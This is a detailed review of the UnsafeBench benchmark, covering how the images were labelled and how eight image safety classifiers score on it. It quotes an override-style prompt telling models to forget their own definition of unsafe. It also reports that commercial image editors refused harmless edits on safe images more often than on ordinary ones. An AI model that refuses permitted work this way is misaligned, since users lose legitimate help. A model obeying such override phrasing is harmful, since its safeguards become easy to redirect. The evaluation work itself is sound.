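# UnsafeBench: testing image safety classifiers on real and AI-generated images

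## What UnsafeBench is and how its images were collected and labelled

UnsafeBench is a set of 10,146 images labelled by hand as safe or unsafe, and a test of how well eight image safety classifiers tell the two apart. About half of the images come from the web and half from AI image generators. Five of the six authors, Yiting Qu, Xinyue Shen, Yixin Wu, Michael Backes and Yang Zhang, worked at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, and the sixth, Savvas Zannettou, at Delft University of Technology. They posted a first preprint in May 2024 (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *UnsafeBench*) and presented the final paper at the CCS computer security conference in Taipei in October 2025 (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *UnsafeBench*). The conference paper is the version of record. The preprints have the same image counts but a very different figure for agreement between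 the labellers.

An image safety classifier is a program that labels an image safe or unsafe under some definition of unsafe. Online platforms use classifiers to check the images their users post, and developers of image generators use them to check output before anyone sees it. Stable Diffusion, a popular open generator, has a built-in filter that checks for 20 sensitive concepts such as "nude" and "sex". LAION, which publishes large image collections for training AI models, used two classifiers to report unsafe images in its own data. Researchers who propose safer generators also use classifiers to judge whether their methods work, so a classifier's systematic errors carry over into their results.

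Qu and colleagues argue that, despite all this use, nobody had tested the classifiers thoroughly across many kinds of harm, or on AI-generated images. Most had been trained on real-world images, and several covered little besides nudity. AI-generated images differ in style and pixel statistics, so it was unclear whether classifiers trained only on real images would still work on them.

The programs are of two kinds. A conventional classifier is a small model that does only this job. Many are built on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to turn an image into a list of numbers describing its content. The classifier itself is a small component that uses those numbers to label the image safe or unsafe. A vision-language model (VLM), such as GPT-4V or the open model LLaVA, is a general system that takes an image and a written instruction and answers in text, so one can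 ask it whether the image is safe.

The main measure in UnsafeBench for both families of classifiers is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. For example, if a test set has 80 unsafe images and a classifier flags 50 images, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is about 0.62.

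F1 also depends on the base rate, the share of test images labelled unsafe. A rule that flags every image has perfect recall and a precision equal to the base rate p, so its F1 is 2p/(1+p). At a base rate of 0.4, roughly that of UnsafeBench as a whole, this rule scores 0.57, so an F1 of 0.6 means little unless the base rate is known.

### The eleven categories

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what makes an image unsafe. They took their definition from the content policy for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, in the version that the UnsafeBench project site dates to 6 April 2022. The policy has eleven categories.

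| Category | What the policy put under it (shortened) |
|---|---|
| Hate | Hateful symbols, negative stereotypes, likening groups to animals or objects |
| Harassment | Mocking, threatening or bullying an individual |
| Violence | Violent acts, the suffering or humiliation of others |
| Self-Harm | Suicide, cutting, eating disorders |
| Sexual | Nudity, sexual acts and services, content meant to arouse |
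| Shocking | Bodily fluids, obscene gestures, other subjects that may disgust |
| Illegal Activity | Drug use, theft, vandalism |
| Deception | Major conspiracies, events tied to ongoing geopolitical events |
| Political | Politicians, ballot boxes, protests, campaign material |
| Public and Personal Health | Treatment, prevention, diagnosis or spread of disease, people who are ill |
| Spam | Unsolicited bulk content |

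Some of this is odd for a list of dangers, since a picture of a vaccination falls under Health and one of a politician at a rally falls under Political. The policy's origin explains much of this. OpenAI had only just begun to show DALL·E 2 to a limited number of trusted users, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). The policy opened by barring images "that are not G-rated or that could cause harm", as quoted in a Mozilla Foundation essay, where G is the film rating for general audiences. The list therefore describes everything a cautious company wanted to keep out of an early product, including images that weren't harmful.

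Other categories have a different problem, which is that the image alone doesn't provide enough information to label it. Whether a casino advertisement is unsolicited bulk content depends on how it was sent. A photograph of the Moon landing is deceptive only with a misleading caption. The Political, Health, Spam and Deception categories together contain 1,363 of the 4,048 unsafe images, about a third, so they strongly affect any overall score.

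Three of the four categories do, however, appear in more than one company's policy. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the eleven headings with more recent policies from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen. All three companies prohibit Spam and Deception, and OpenAI and Google prohibit content under Health. Only OpenAI's policy includes Political. Qwen's policy omits Self-Harm, a category few people would drop. The comparison covers only headings, and a company that bans some content under "health" does not necessarily ban every picture of a hospital ward. A moderator with a different rulebook would still have to review these categories before trusting a score on them.

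### From 158 keywords to 12,932 images

To find candidate images, Qu and colleagues broke each definition into one to five search phrases, such as "hateful symbols" and "negative stereotypes" for Hate. These phrases were very broad, so the team asked Vicuna-33b, an open language model, for ten more specific examples per category. Its examples for Hate included the swastika, the Confederate flag and the Ku Klux Klan hood. They chose Vicuna because it was more likely than other models to comply with sensitive requests. Three annotators independently checked whether each keyword suited its category and overlapped little with the rest, and the team dropped the doubtful ones. That left 158 keywords, between 12 and 16 per category.

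Some categories still overlap after the check. Eating disorders appear under both Self-Harm and Shocking. Drug use is listed under Illegal Activity, drug abuse under Self-Harm, and substance abuse under Health. This overlap affects the scores by category because UnsafeBench gives each unsafe image exactly one category, so the scores depend on which one the labellers chose in such cases.

The team ran the keywords through two collections with public text search. LAION-5B lists 5.85 billion image-text pairs from web pages. Lexica is a gallery of more than five million images that users made with generators, mostly Stable Diffusion. Qu and colleagues explain in the first preprint that they treat LAION-5B images as real-world because its makers collected it in March 2022, and image generators became popular only after July of that year. "Real-world" therefore means that an image came from the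 web before generators were in wide use, and the category includes cartoons, posters and memes as well as photographs.

Lexica returned 50 images per keyword. The team requested 100 per keyword from LAION-5B because some of its links were dead and others were duplicates. After removing duplicates, they had 12,932 images, 7,117 from Lexica and 5,815 from LAION-5B. That was about 90% of the 7,900 images the Lexica searches could have returned at most, and 37% of the 15,800 possible from LAION-5B.

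That second percentage matters to anyone hoping to repeat the collection, because LAION-5B consists of links, and links keep breaking. A larger obstacle is that LAION took the whole collection offline in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. A new search with the same 158 keywords would therefore cover a different list of links and a different set of surviving pages. In practice, checking the work of Qu and colleagues requires their copy of the images. One of Vicuna's examples for Illegal Activity was "child pornography", but they state that their dataset contains no such material.

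### Two rounds of labelling

Three of the authors checked every image by hand, because a search for "knife attacks" also returns kitchen knives and film posters. Qu's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Mitigating Risks in Real-World and AI-Generated Visual Content*, names them as Qu, Shen and Wu. In the first round, two of them independently marked each image safe, unsafe or not applicable, using the policy definitions. "Not applicable" was mainly for noise, such as a blurred picture or one with unreadable text. If the two disagreed, the third also labelled the image and the majority won. The UnsafeBench paper has no rule for cases where all three chose different labels. In the second round, the labellers assigned each unsafe image a category, choosing the predominant one if several applied.

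The team discarded only the "not applicable" images. The category counts in the table come from a later preprint (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *UnsafeBench*) because the conference paper omits them. The base rates follow from the counts.

| Source | Collected | Safe | Unsafe | Discarded | Base rate | Fewest unsafe | Most unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B (real-world) | 5,815 | 3,228 | 1,832 | 755 | 36% | Self-Harm, 72 | Sexual, 352 |
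| Lexica (AI-generated) | 7,117 | 2,870 | 2,216 | 2,031 | 44% | Hate, 44 | Shocking, 457 |
| Both | 12,932 | 6,098 | 4,048 | 2,786 | 40% | Hate, 160 | Sexual, 683 |

The two halves of the dataset are nearly equal in size, at 5,060 and 5,086 images, but the share of unsafe images varies widely by category and source. Among AI-generated images, 44 of 451 (10%) are unsafe in the Hate category, compared with 457 of 637 (72%) in Shocking. Only 27% of real-world Shocking images are unsafe. In Political, the share is 41% among real-world images and 76% among AI-generated ones. A classifier that labels every image unsafe would score an F1 of 0.18 on the AI-generated Hate images and 0.84 on the AI-generated Shocking images, so a gap in F1 between categories or sources can come from these proportions alone.

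The small cells are also a concern. With 44 unsafe images, each one a classifier misses lowers its recall by more than two percentage points.

The labellers discarded 29% of the Lexica images and 13% of those from LAION-5B. If many of the discarded Lexica images had garbled text or smeared detail, which were common faults in the generators of the time, then the AI-generated half of the dataset has fewer of these faults than the images a filter on a generator's output has to check.

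### How far the labellers agreed

The authors report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 in both preprints and 0.697 in the conference paper. This statistic compares the agreement among labellers with the agreement expected by chance: κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed share of agreeing pairs of labels and Pₑ is the share expected if people assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A value of 0.47 usually counts as moderate agreement and 0.697 as substantial.

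| Text | Kappa, LAION-5B | Kappa, Lexica | Kappa, all | Image counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 | as above |
| Conference paper (October 2025) | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.697 | identical |

Qu and colleagues give no reason for the change. Qu still reports 0.47 in the dissertation she defended in May 2025, five months before the conference. A new method of calculation seems likelier than new labels, because relabelling the images would almost certainly have shifted some totals, and every total is the same, including the number of discarded images.

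The conference paper reports an agreement percentage of 0.780. If this is P, a kappa of 0.697 is impossible with three labels, because Pₑ would be at least one third and kappa at most 0.67. If each of the eleven unsafe categories counts as a separate label, alongside safe and not applicable, the published totals give a Pₑ of about 0.28 and kappa is about 0.695, almost exactly the printed value. The newer figure may therefore measure agreement on the category as well as on safety.

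This is a guess from arithmetic, and it leaves a discrepancy unexplained. On three labels, a kappa of 0.47 corresponds to raw agreement of about 66%. Finer labels give people more ways to disagree, so the same raw labels should have produced agreement below 66%, not 78%. Only the authors can resolve it, and until they do, it seems prudent to assume that the first two labellers disagreed on between a fifth and a third of the images.

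In the first preprint, Qu and colleagues concede that 0.47 "is not perfect". They say they brought in a third person because perceptions of unsafe images vary even under one shared definition. The third person's vote settles the label, but a borderline image is still borderline, and a classifier that agrees with the outvoted labeller is marked wrong.

The team had decent reasons to label the images themselves. They did not want to expose outsiders to distressing material, and they thought the task needed expertise. They also set exposure limits, scheduled breaks and held regular mental health check-ins. The drawback is that a few close colleagues checked the keywords, made the labels and designed the test, and their own classifier, PerspectiveVision, was later trained on the same labels. Nobody outside the group helped decide which images counted as unsafe. A second set of labels on even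 a few hundred images, from people in other countries or from working moderators, would have shown how much the labels depend on the three annotators.

### Hard safe images in an unusual mix

Qu and colleagues deliberately drew the safe images in UnsafeBench from the same searches as the unsafe ones. A classifier can easily learn to separate pornography from pictures of cats, so they wanted to test it on acceptable images that resemble unsafe ones. This design is sound for finding weaknesses, but it also makes the set very different from the stream of images on a platform, in two ways that have opposite effects.

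The first is the base rate. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On a set where 40% of images are unsafe, its precision is 84% and its F1 is 0.82. On a platform where one image in a thousand is unsafe, the same error rates give a precision of 0.8%, so more than 99% of its flags are false alarms. The second is the difficulty of the safe images. Most uploads are ordinary pictures of things like holidays and meals, and a classifier that wrongly flags 10% of UnsafeBench's safe images would presumably flag far fewer of those. The balance between the two effects depends on the platform, so an F1 score from UnsafeBench can't be used as an estimate of F1 on a platform. It is better suited to comparing classifiers on the same images.

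The keywords also limit which unsafe images are in the dataset, because a text search finds images associated with well-known symbols or acts. An image whose meaning depends on a local code, or on a symbol that Vicuna did not list, was unlikely to be collected. Many of the examples for Hate are American or European.

### Access and a recent reuse

The images are available on request through the hosting site Hugging Face, and the UnsafeBench site allows only research use. These restrictions let others check the results without giving everyone access to thousands of unsafe images.

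EditSafetyBench, a 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, is built from UnsafeBench images. Wu, Backes and Zhang worked on both benchmarks. EditSafetyBench tests whether systems that edit a picture on instruction take account of what the picture shows, which required images with labels beyond dispute. To find them, the team ran all of UnsafeBench through OpenAI's moderation model, which scores an image for several kinds of harm, and took the highest score as the image's overall risk. In each category, they kept the 30 safe images with the lowest risk scores and the 30 unsafe images with the highest, drawing half of each group from LAION-5B and half from Lexica, for a total of 660 images. The average risk score was 0.0009 for the safe images and 0.3255 for the unsafe ones.

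EditSafetyBench filters out the borderline cases that UnsafeBench set out to include. This is a sensible way to avoid the doubts about labelling, but it builds in the moderation model's criteria for harm. Even the highest-scoring unsafe images average only about a third on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model's scores match the human labels rather loosely.

The same study has some evidence on how hard the safe images are. Yang and colleagues gave two commercial editors harmless instructions, such as adjusting the brightness or blurring private details, for the safe UnsafeBench images and for 200 ordinary pictures from another dataset. The editors refused more requests on the UnsafeBench images, even though these were the safe images that the moderation model had rated least unsafe. Going by their allow rates, Google's Gemini refused about 11% of requests on the UnsafeBench images and 3.6% on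 the ordinary ones, while OpenAI's GPT Image refused 7% and 0.7%. (The paper's own comparison gives 14.0% and 11.5% for UnsafeBench, but those numbers also include edits to unsafe images.)

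## Running and scoring the eight classifiers

Qu and colleagues ran five conventional classifiers and three VLMs on the labelled images. All eight were in use in 2023 and 2024, so the scores below apply to tools from that period.

### Five conventional classifiers

Q16 is named after question 16 of a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might cause anxiety. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced the classifier, which uses CLIP. CLIP turns both images and sentences into vectors, or lists of numbers, and an image's vector is close to that of a fitting caption. A simple classifier can therefore compare an image with two sentences, one for morally positive content and one for negative, and choose the closer. It measures closeness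 by cosine similarity, v·z / (‖v‖‖z‖), for an image vector v and a sentence vector z. Handwritten sentences did no better than older image models, so Schramowski and colleagues replaced them with two adjustable vectors. They used gradient descent to move these vectors until each training image was closer to the right one, and left CLIP unchanged.

Q16's training images came from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), a set of 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. Schramowski and colleagues counted images with an average rating below 2.5 as negative (962) and those above 3.5 as positive (712), and left out the 1,267 in between. Q16 reached 96.3% accuracy in cross-validation, and 60 training images were enough to pass 90%. Without the ambiguous images, this test was much easier than UnsafeBench, where the safe images resemble the unsafe ones.

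Schramowski and colleagues built Q16 as a first pass for human reviewers, which differs from how it was later used. They made it "conservative", meaning that it should catch everything potentially inappropriate. It flagged 40,501 of the about 1.3 million object photographs in ImageNet. The most common objects in the flagged images were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and hundreds of the images showed ticks and spiders. The developers advised against deleting images based on these flags.

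MultiHeaded is an earlier classifier from the UnsafeBench group. It feeds the numbers CLIP produces for an image into five small networks, or heads, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political content. According to Qu's dissertation, the team labelled 800 images from four image generators and used 60% of them for training. Only 35 of the 800 were hateful, so the hate head probably learned from about 21 hateful images. On the remaining 40%, MultiHeaded had an F1 of 0.82, against 0.59 for Q16 and 0.55 for the Stable Diffusion filter. MultiHeaded had an advantage in this comparison because its training images came from the same generators and prompts as the test images.

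The Stable Diffusion filter (SD_Filter) compares an image's CLIP vector with the vectors of 20 sensitive concepts and blocks the image if its similarity to any of them exceeds a preset threshold. NSFW_Detector, which LAION uses to score its collections, is a small network on top of CLIP that mainly detects nudity and sexual content. It was trained on a subset of LAION-400M, an earlier collection of web images.

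NudeNet is the only one of the five that doesn't use CLIP. It uses Xception, an older image-recognition network, and was trained on roughly 160,000 automatically labeled images. UnsafeBench tested the NudeNet package's classifier, which labels the whole image, rather than its detector, which draws boxes around exposed body parts.

### Turning three VLMs into classifiers

The VLMs were LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, two open models with about seven billion parameters each, and a preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4V. These models answered in free text, so Qu and colleagues needed a procedure to get a single label from the answers.

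They put each image to each model three times, with different instructions:

- The bare prompt asked the model to classify the image as "safe" or "unsafe", which left the definition to the model.
- The definition prompt added the policy's text for the category and asked for a label on that basis.
- The override prompt put a further instruction before the definition: "Forget about your definition of unsafe images and adhere to this new one".

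Some answers were long or evasive. InstructBLIP, for example, occasionally described the picture without judging whether it was safe. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain. RoBERTa classified 99.2% of 600 sampled answers correctly. About 0.1% of answers were uncertain, and these got a random label. The majority of the three labels then became the tested model's final answer.

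Two of these choices affect the scores. First, the team counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe", reasoning that the image had triggered the model's safeguards. A refusal on a harmless image therefore counted as a false alarm, and the paper doesn't report how many refusals there were. Second, the prompt defined only the category the image belonged to, such as Hate, and left out the other ten, so the model had only one kind of harm to look for. The category of a new upload isn't known in advance, so a platform would have to ask eleven separate questions or put all the definitions into one prompt, and either could change the error rates.

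### Which categories each classifier covers

Qu and colleagues scored each classifier only on the categories within its scope, because it would be unfair to mark down a nudity classifier for missing a swastika. They used each classifier's documentation and training data to decide which of the eleven categories applied, and left the other cells of the results table blank.

Matching Q16 to the categories took some interpretation, because "morally negative" isn't one of them. SMID covers concepts such as harm, inequality, degradation and deception, and the team matched these to nine categories, all except Sexual and Spam. They assigned MultiHeaded the five categories its heads cover, NSFW_Detector Sexual and Harassment, and NudeNet only Sexual. They assumed that GPT-4V covered all eleven because the list came from OpenAI. They assumed the same of LLaVA and InstructBLIP because both were trained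 on instruction data that GPT-4V generated.

These judgements are reasonable, but others were possible. An image of a politician at a rally is unsafe under the policy but not obviously immoral, so Q16's low score on Political may simply reflect a different definition of unsafe. Q16 has no score for Sexual, although Schramowski and colleagues found that it flagged some nudity in ImageNet. The paper's tables are also inconsistent in places. The coverage table lists two categories for the Stable Diffusion filter, but the results table has a score for only one. MultiHeaded has a score of 0.000 on real-world Self-Harm images, a category outside its listed scope.

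A blank cell means that nobody reported a score. Blank cells affect comparisons between classifiers, because an average over the filled cells covers one category for NudeNet and eleven for GPT-4V.

### F1 by category

The table shows the F1 scores on real-world and AI-generated images together. The bottom row comes from a preprint in which Qu and colleagues gave a total for each VLM. The column for flagging every image is calculated from the published image counts and does not appear in the paper.

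| Category | Flag every image | GPT-4V | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | Q16 | MultiHeaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.278 | 0.423 | 0.210 | 0.270 | 0.533 | 0.292 |
| Harassment | 0.366 | 0.681 | 0.189 | 0.368 | 0.475 | – |
| Violence | 0.594 | 0.738 | 0.550 | 0.615 | 0.648 | 0.426 |
| Self-Harm | 0.314 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.333 | 0.483 | – |
| Sexual | 0.786 | 0.847 | 0.780 | 0.777 | – | 0.757 |
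| Shocking | 0.681 | 0.839 | 0.800 | 0.697 | 0.784 | 0.749 |
| Illegal Activity | 0.686 | 0.780 | 0.519 | 0.687 | 0.571 | – |
| Deception | 0.516 | 0.673 | 0.332 | 0.506 | 0.652 | – |
| Political | 0.739 | 0.780 | 0.266 | 0.660 | 0.482 | 0.600 |
| Health | 0.532 | 0.492 | 0.575 | 0.545 | 0.498 | – |
| Spam | 0.568 | 0.537 | 0.054 | 0.490 | – | – |
| All images | 0.570 | 0.709 | 0.549 | 0.559 | – | – |

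On Sexual, the Stable Diffusion filter scored 0.785, NSFW_Detector 0.738 and NudeNet 0.624. NSFW_Detector also scored 0.449 on Harassment.

GPT-4V performed best overall. It led outright in eight categories and tied with LLaVA on Self-Harm. Q16 beat it on Hate, and three classifiers beat it on Health. The paper's text lists Hate and Deception as the exceptions to its lead, but GPT-4V leads on Deception in the paper's table. Among the conventional classifiers, Q16 had the widest coverage, with scores from 0.475 to 0.784.

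Qu and colleagues conclude that classifiers detect Sexual and Shocking images most effectively, with average F1 scores close to 0.8, and that Hate, Harassment and Self-Harm need the most improvement. This is doubtful because F1 also depends on the share of images that are unsafe, so the scores alone can't establish that sexual images are easier to classify. About 65% of the images in the Sexual category are unsafe, so a rule that flags everything scores 0.786, and only GPT-4V did better. In the Hate category, 16% are unsafe, and the same rule scores 0.278. GPT-4V beat this rule by 0.06 on Sexual and by more than 0.3 on Harassment, one of the supposedly weak categories.

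A classifier that scores below the rule of flagging every image can still be useful, because F1 favours classifiers that flag freely when most test images are unsafe. NudeNet, for example, may miss many sexual images but raise few false alarms, which would make it more useful than a filter that blocks everything. Checking this would require separate rates for missed images and false alarms, which the paper gives only for Hate.

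LLaVA and InstructBLIP scored slightly below the rule over the whole dataset, and no model beat the rule on Spam. LLaVA's Spam score of 0.054 means it caught fewer than 25 of the 316 unsafe images. The low score may reflect a different standard for what counts as unsafe, such as whether a picture of a poker table qualifies, more than a failure to recognize what the images show.

### Prompt wording and cost

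GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 with the bare prompt, 0.68 with the definition prompt and 0.71 with the override prompt. The images and the model were the same each time, so the 0.10 gain came from the wording alone. Most of it came from telling the model which definition to use.

Qu and colleagues recommend using several prompts and taking a majority vote to get reliable answers. But in their results the vote scored 0.709, almost exactly the same as the override prompt alone. The vote is safer for a user who has no labelled images and can't tell which prompt is best, but someone with a small labelled sample could choose one prompt and make a third as many queries.

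Classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V took 50 minutes and cost about $20, so Qu and colleagues considered it impractical for large image collections. The paper's wording suggests that this was for one prompt, in which case the vote would have cost about $60. Even with one prompt, a platform with a million uploads a day would have paid about $20,000 a day.

Researchers who test image generators have mostly preferred small, fast classifiers. A common method is to run Q16 and NudeNet together and count an image as unsafe if either one flags it. NudeNet fills the gap in Q16's coverage, so together they cover every category except Spam. The pair's F1 over those ten categories was 0.665, compared with 0.571 for flagging every image. Adding NudeNet's flags to Q16's catches more unsafe images than Q16 alone, but it also adds NudeNet's false alarms.

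*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) still uses Q16 and NudeNet to evaluate the output of image generators. However, it uses NudeNet's detector, keeping any detection with a confidence of at least 0.6, so the UnsafeBench score for NudeNet's classifier doesn't apply to that set-up.

### A worked example: Hate

The Hate category contains 160 unsafe and 830 safe images. Qu and colleagues report the false-negative rate, which is the share of unsafe images a classifier misses, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of safe images it wrongly flags. The counts, precision and F1 in the table follow from these rates.

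| | GPT-4V | Q16 |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | 0.144 | 0.306 |
| False-positive rate | 0.425 | 0.166 |
| Hateful images caught | 137 | 111 |
| Hateful images missed | 23 | 49 |
| Safe images flagged | 353 | 138 |
| Precision | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| F1 from these counts | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The F1 for GPT-4V matches the published 0.423. The F1 for Q16 is slightly above the published 0.533, and rounding doesn't explain the difference.

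GPT-4V has a lower F1 than the other classifier, although it misses fewer than half as many hateful images. It flags 490 images, of which 137 are hateful, so nearly three in four flags are wrong. F1 equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), which weights misses and false alarms equally. Because there are five times as many safe images as unsafe ones, false alarms lower the score more than misses do.

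A platform is unlikely to weigh the two errors equally. If it removes flagged images automatically, Q16 would delete far fewer legitimate posts than GPT-4V. If human moderators check every flag and a missed image could contribute to a harassment campaign, GPT-4V might be worth the extra work. On these images, replacing Q16 with GPT-4V would catch 26 more hateful images but raise 215 more false alarms, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss is at least eight times as harmful as a false alarm.

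This threshold rises as hateful images become rarer. At a base rate p, it is about 1.6 × (1 − p)/p, so if one image in a thousand were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 1,600 times as bad as a false alarm. Because Q16 computes a probability before it gives a label, a platform could adjust Q16's cutoff to catch more hateful images instead of switching to GPT-4V. UnsafeBench tests each classifier at only one setting, so it doesn't show how many false alarms this would add.

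For researchers who use Q16 to measure how often a generator produces unsafe images, false alarms are a larger problem. If 2% of a generator's images were hateful and Q16 made errors at the rates in the table, it would flag about 17.7% of all the images. If a new safety method halved the hateful share to 1%, Q16 would still flag 17.1%, and sampling noise could easily hide the improvement. The false alarm rate of 0.166 comes from safe images that a search for hateful content returned, so this case is pessimistic, but prompts meant to provoke unsafe output may well produce similar images.

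Qu and colleagues also report that GPT-4V and Q16 missed the same 58 images with hateful content. These can't all come from the 160 images in the Hate category, because GPT-4V missed only 23 of those and Q16 only 49. The number may include hateful images from other categories, but the paper doesn't explain it. Both classifiers missed some images of well-known symbols, including swastika tattoos and versions of the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature that is common on the message board 4chan.

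## Whether AI-generated images are harder to classify

Qu and colleagues conclude that AI-generated images make classifiers less accurate and easier to fool. They attribute this to distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it classifies. In a preprint, they wrote that this shift degrades the effectiveness of classifiers trained only on real-world images, but in the conference paper they wrote "potential degraded effectiveness", which fits the scores better.

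The AI-generated images in UnsafeBench have higher entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, than the real-world images (7.14 against 5.51), and a slightly lower signal-to-noise ratio (20.42 against 21.60). CLIP also gives the two groups visibly different vectors. Some of these differences may come from subject matter, since the real-world images include posters and cartoons with large areas of flat colour. The differences also don't necessarily lead to more classification errors.

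### Average scores by source

The table compares each classifier's F1 on real and AI-generated images with the F1 from flagging every image in the same categories. The last two columns are calculated from the published image counts and do not appear in the paper.

| Classifier | Categories | Real-world | AI-generated | Flag all, real-world | Flag all, AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.817 | 0.757 |
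| NSFW_Detector | Sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.817 | 0.757 |
| NudeNet | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.817 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | All eleven | 0.712 | 0.707 | 0.532 | 0.607 |
| Q16 | Nine | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| InstructBLIP | All eleven | 0.520 | 0.589 | 0.532 | 0.607 |
| LLaVA | All eleven | 0.426 | 0.634 | 0.532 | 0.607 |
| MultiHeaded | Five | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

F1 is clearly lower on AI-generated images than on real ones for three classifiers, almost the same for GPT-4V and higher for the other four. The paper's chart gives NSFW_Detector averages of 0.33 on real images and 0.20 on AI-generated ones. These can't be right, because each is lower than both of the category scores it averages, so the table uses the classifier's Sexual score instead. Its F1 on Harassment, its only other category, falls from 0.517 to 0.259.

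GPT-4V's result depends on the averaging method. The figures above pool all the images, so larger categories count for more. The unweighted mean of its eleven category scores falls from 0.694 to 0.613.

Qu and colleagues attribute the pattern to training data. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector, trained on real-world images, did worse on AI-generated ones, while MultiHeaded, trained on AI-generated images, did better on them. LLaVA doesn't fit this explanation well. It processes images with CLIP, which was trained on web images before image generators were common, but its score was 0.2 higher on AI-generated images.

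### Separating difficulty from the base rate

The effect of the base rate on F1 is easiest to see in a formula. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate p,

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f(1 − p)/p),

which is a rearrangement of a formula in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024). With r and f fixed, a higher base rate raises F1, unless the classifier has no false alarms at all. Flagging every image means r = f = 1, so this rule is especially sensitive to the base rate.

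In the Sexual category, 69% of the real-world images and 61% of the AI-generated ones are unsafe, and the rule's score falls from 0.817 to 0.757. So part of the drop for the three nudity classifiers may come from the mix of images. The formula limits how large that part can be. The Stable Diffusion filter's F1 of 0.833 on the real-world images is compatible with many pairs of r and f, from no false alarms to perfect recall with many false alarms. On the AI-generated mix, those pairs would give an F1 between 0.777 and 0.833. The filter scored 0.727, so at least 0.05 of its 0.106 drop comes from worse error rates. NSFW_Detector's score also fell by more than the change in mix can account for. For NudeNet, the mix could account for up to 0.04 of the 0.054 drop, assuming that it flags safe images no more often than unsafe ones.

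The next table applies the same calculation to GPT-4V and Q16. Each arrow runs from the real-world score to the AI-generated one. The ranges, which are not in the paper, show what each classifier would have scored on the AI-generated images if its error rates had not changed.

| Category | Flag every image | GPT-4V | GPT-4V, unchanged rates | Q16 | Q16, unchanged rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
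| Hate | 0.354 → 0.178 | 0.556 → 0.254 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.641 → 0.336 | 0.41–0.64 |
| Harassment | 0.392 → 0.330 | 0.706 → 0.635 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.517 → 0.416 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Violence | 0.565 → 0.619 | 0.774 → 0.712 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.693 → 0.612 | 0.69–0.74 |
| Self-Harm | 0.245 → 0.382 | 0.557 → 0.613 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.421 → 0.521 | 0.42–0.58 |
| Sexual | 0.817 → 0.757 | 0.866 → 0.827 | 0.82–0.87 | – | – |
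| Shocking | 0.421 → 0.835 | 0.724 → 0.875 | 0.72–0.95 | 0.630 → 0.836 | 0.63–0.92 |
| Illegal Activity | 0.718 → 0.664 | 0.897 → 0.701 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.681 → 0.497 | 0.63–0.68 |
| Deception | 0.667 → 0.302 | 0.827 → 0.422 | 0.51–0.83 | 0.762 → 0.384 | 0.41–0.76 |
| Political | 0.586 → 0.861 | 0.605 → 0.909 | 0.61–0.87 | 0.271 → 0.597 | 0.27–0.45 |
| Health | 0.352 → 0.691 | 0.405 → 0.621 | 0.41–0.74 | 0.144 → 0.615 | 0.14–0.32 |
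| Spam | 0.621 → 0.499 | 0.718 → 0.171 | 0.61–0.72 | – | – |

GPT-4V scored below its range in six categories and above it in one, Political. In the other four, the mix alone could explain the change. Q16 scored below its range in five categories and above it in Political and Health. Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, such as GPT-4V's gap on Harassment, where only 79 AI-generated images are unsafe.

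The Violence category gives the clearest evidence for the paper's claim that AI-generated images are harder to classify. Two classifiers did worse on the AI-generated images there, even though the higher base rate of unsafe images should have helped them. But two other classifiers did better. LLaVA's score rose from 0.413 on real images to 0.632 on AI-generated ones, and MultiHeaded's rose from 0.247 to 0.533, far more than the difference in base rates can explain.

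In the Political category, the higher share of unsafe images among AI-generated images may explain much of GPT-4V's 0.30 gain in F1. The size of this effect depends on how often GPT-4V flagged safe images, which the paper doesn't report for this category. The higher share alone would have raised its F1 to about 0.72 if it flagged 30% of the safe images, or to 0.87 if it flagged nearly all of them.

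The largest drop is in Spam, where GPT-4V's scores imply that it caught at least 56% of the unsafe real-world images and at most 28% of the AI-generated ones. A web search for "online casino" probably returns advertisements, while the same search in a gallery of AI-generated art probably returns pictures of casinos. It may have been reasonable to classify those pictures as safe.

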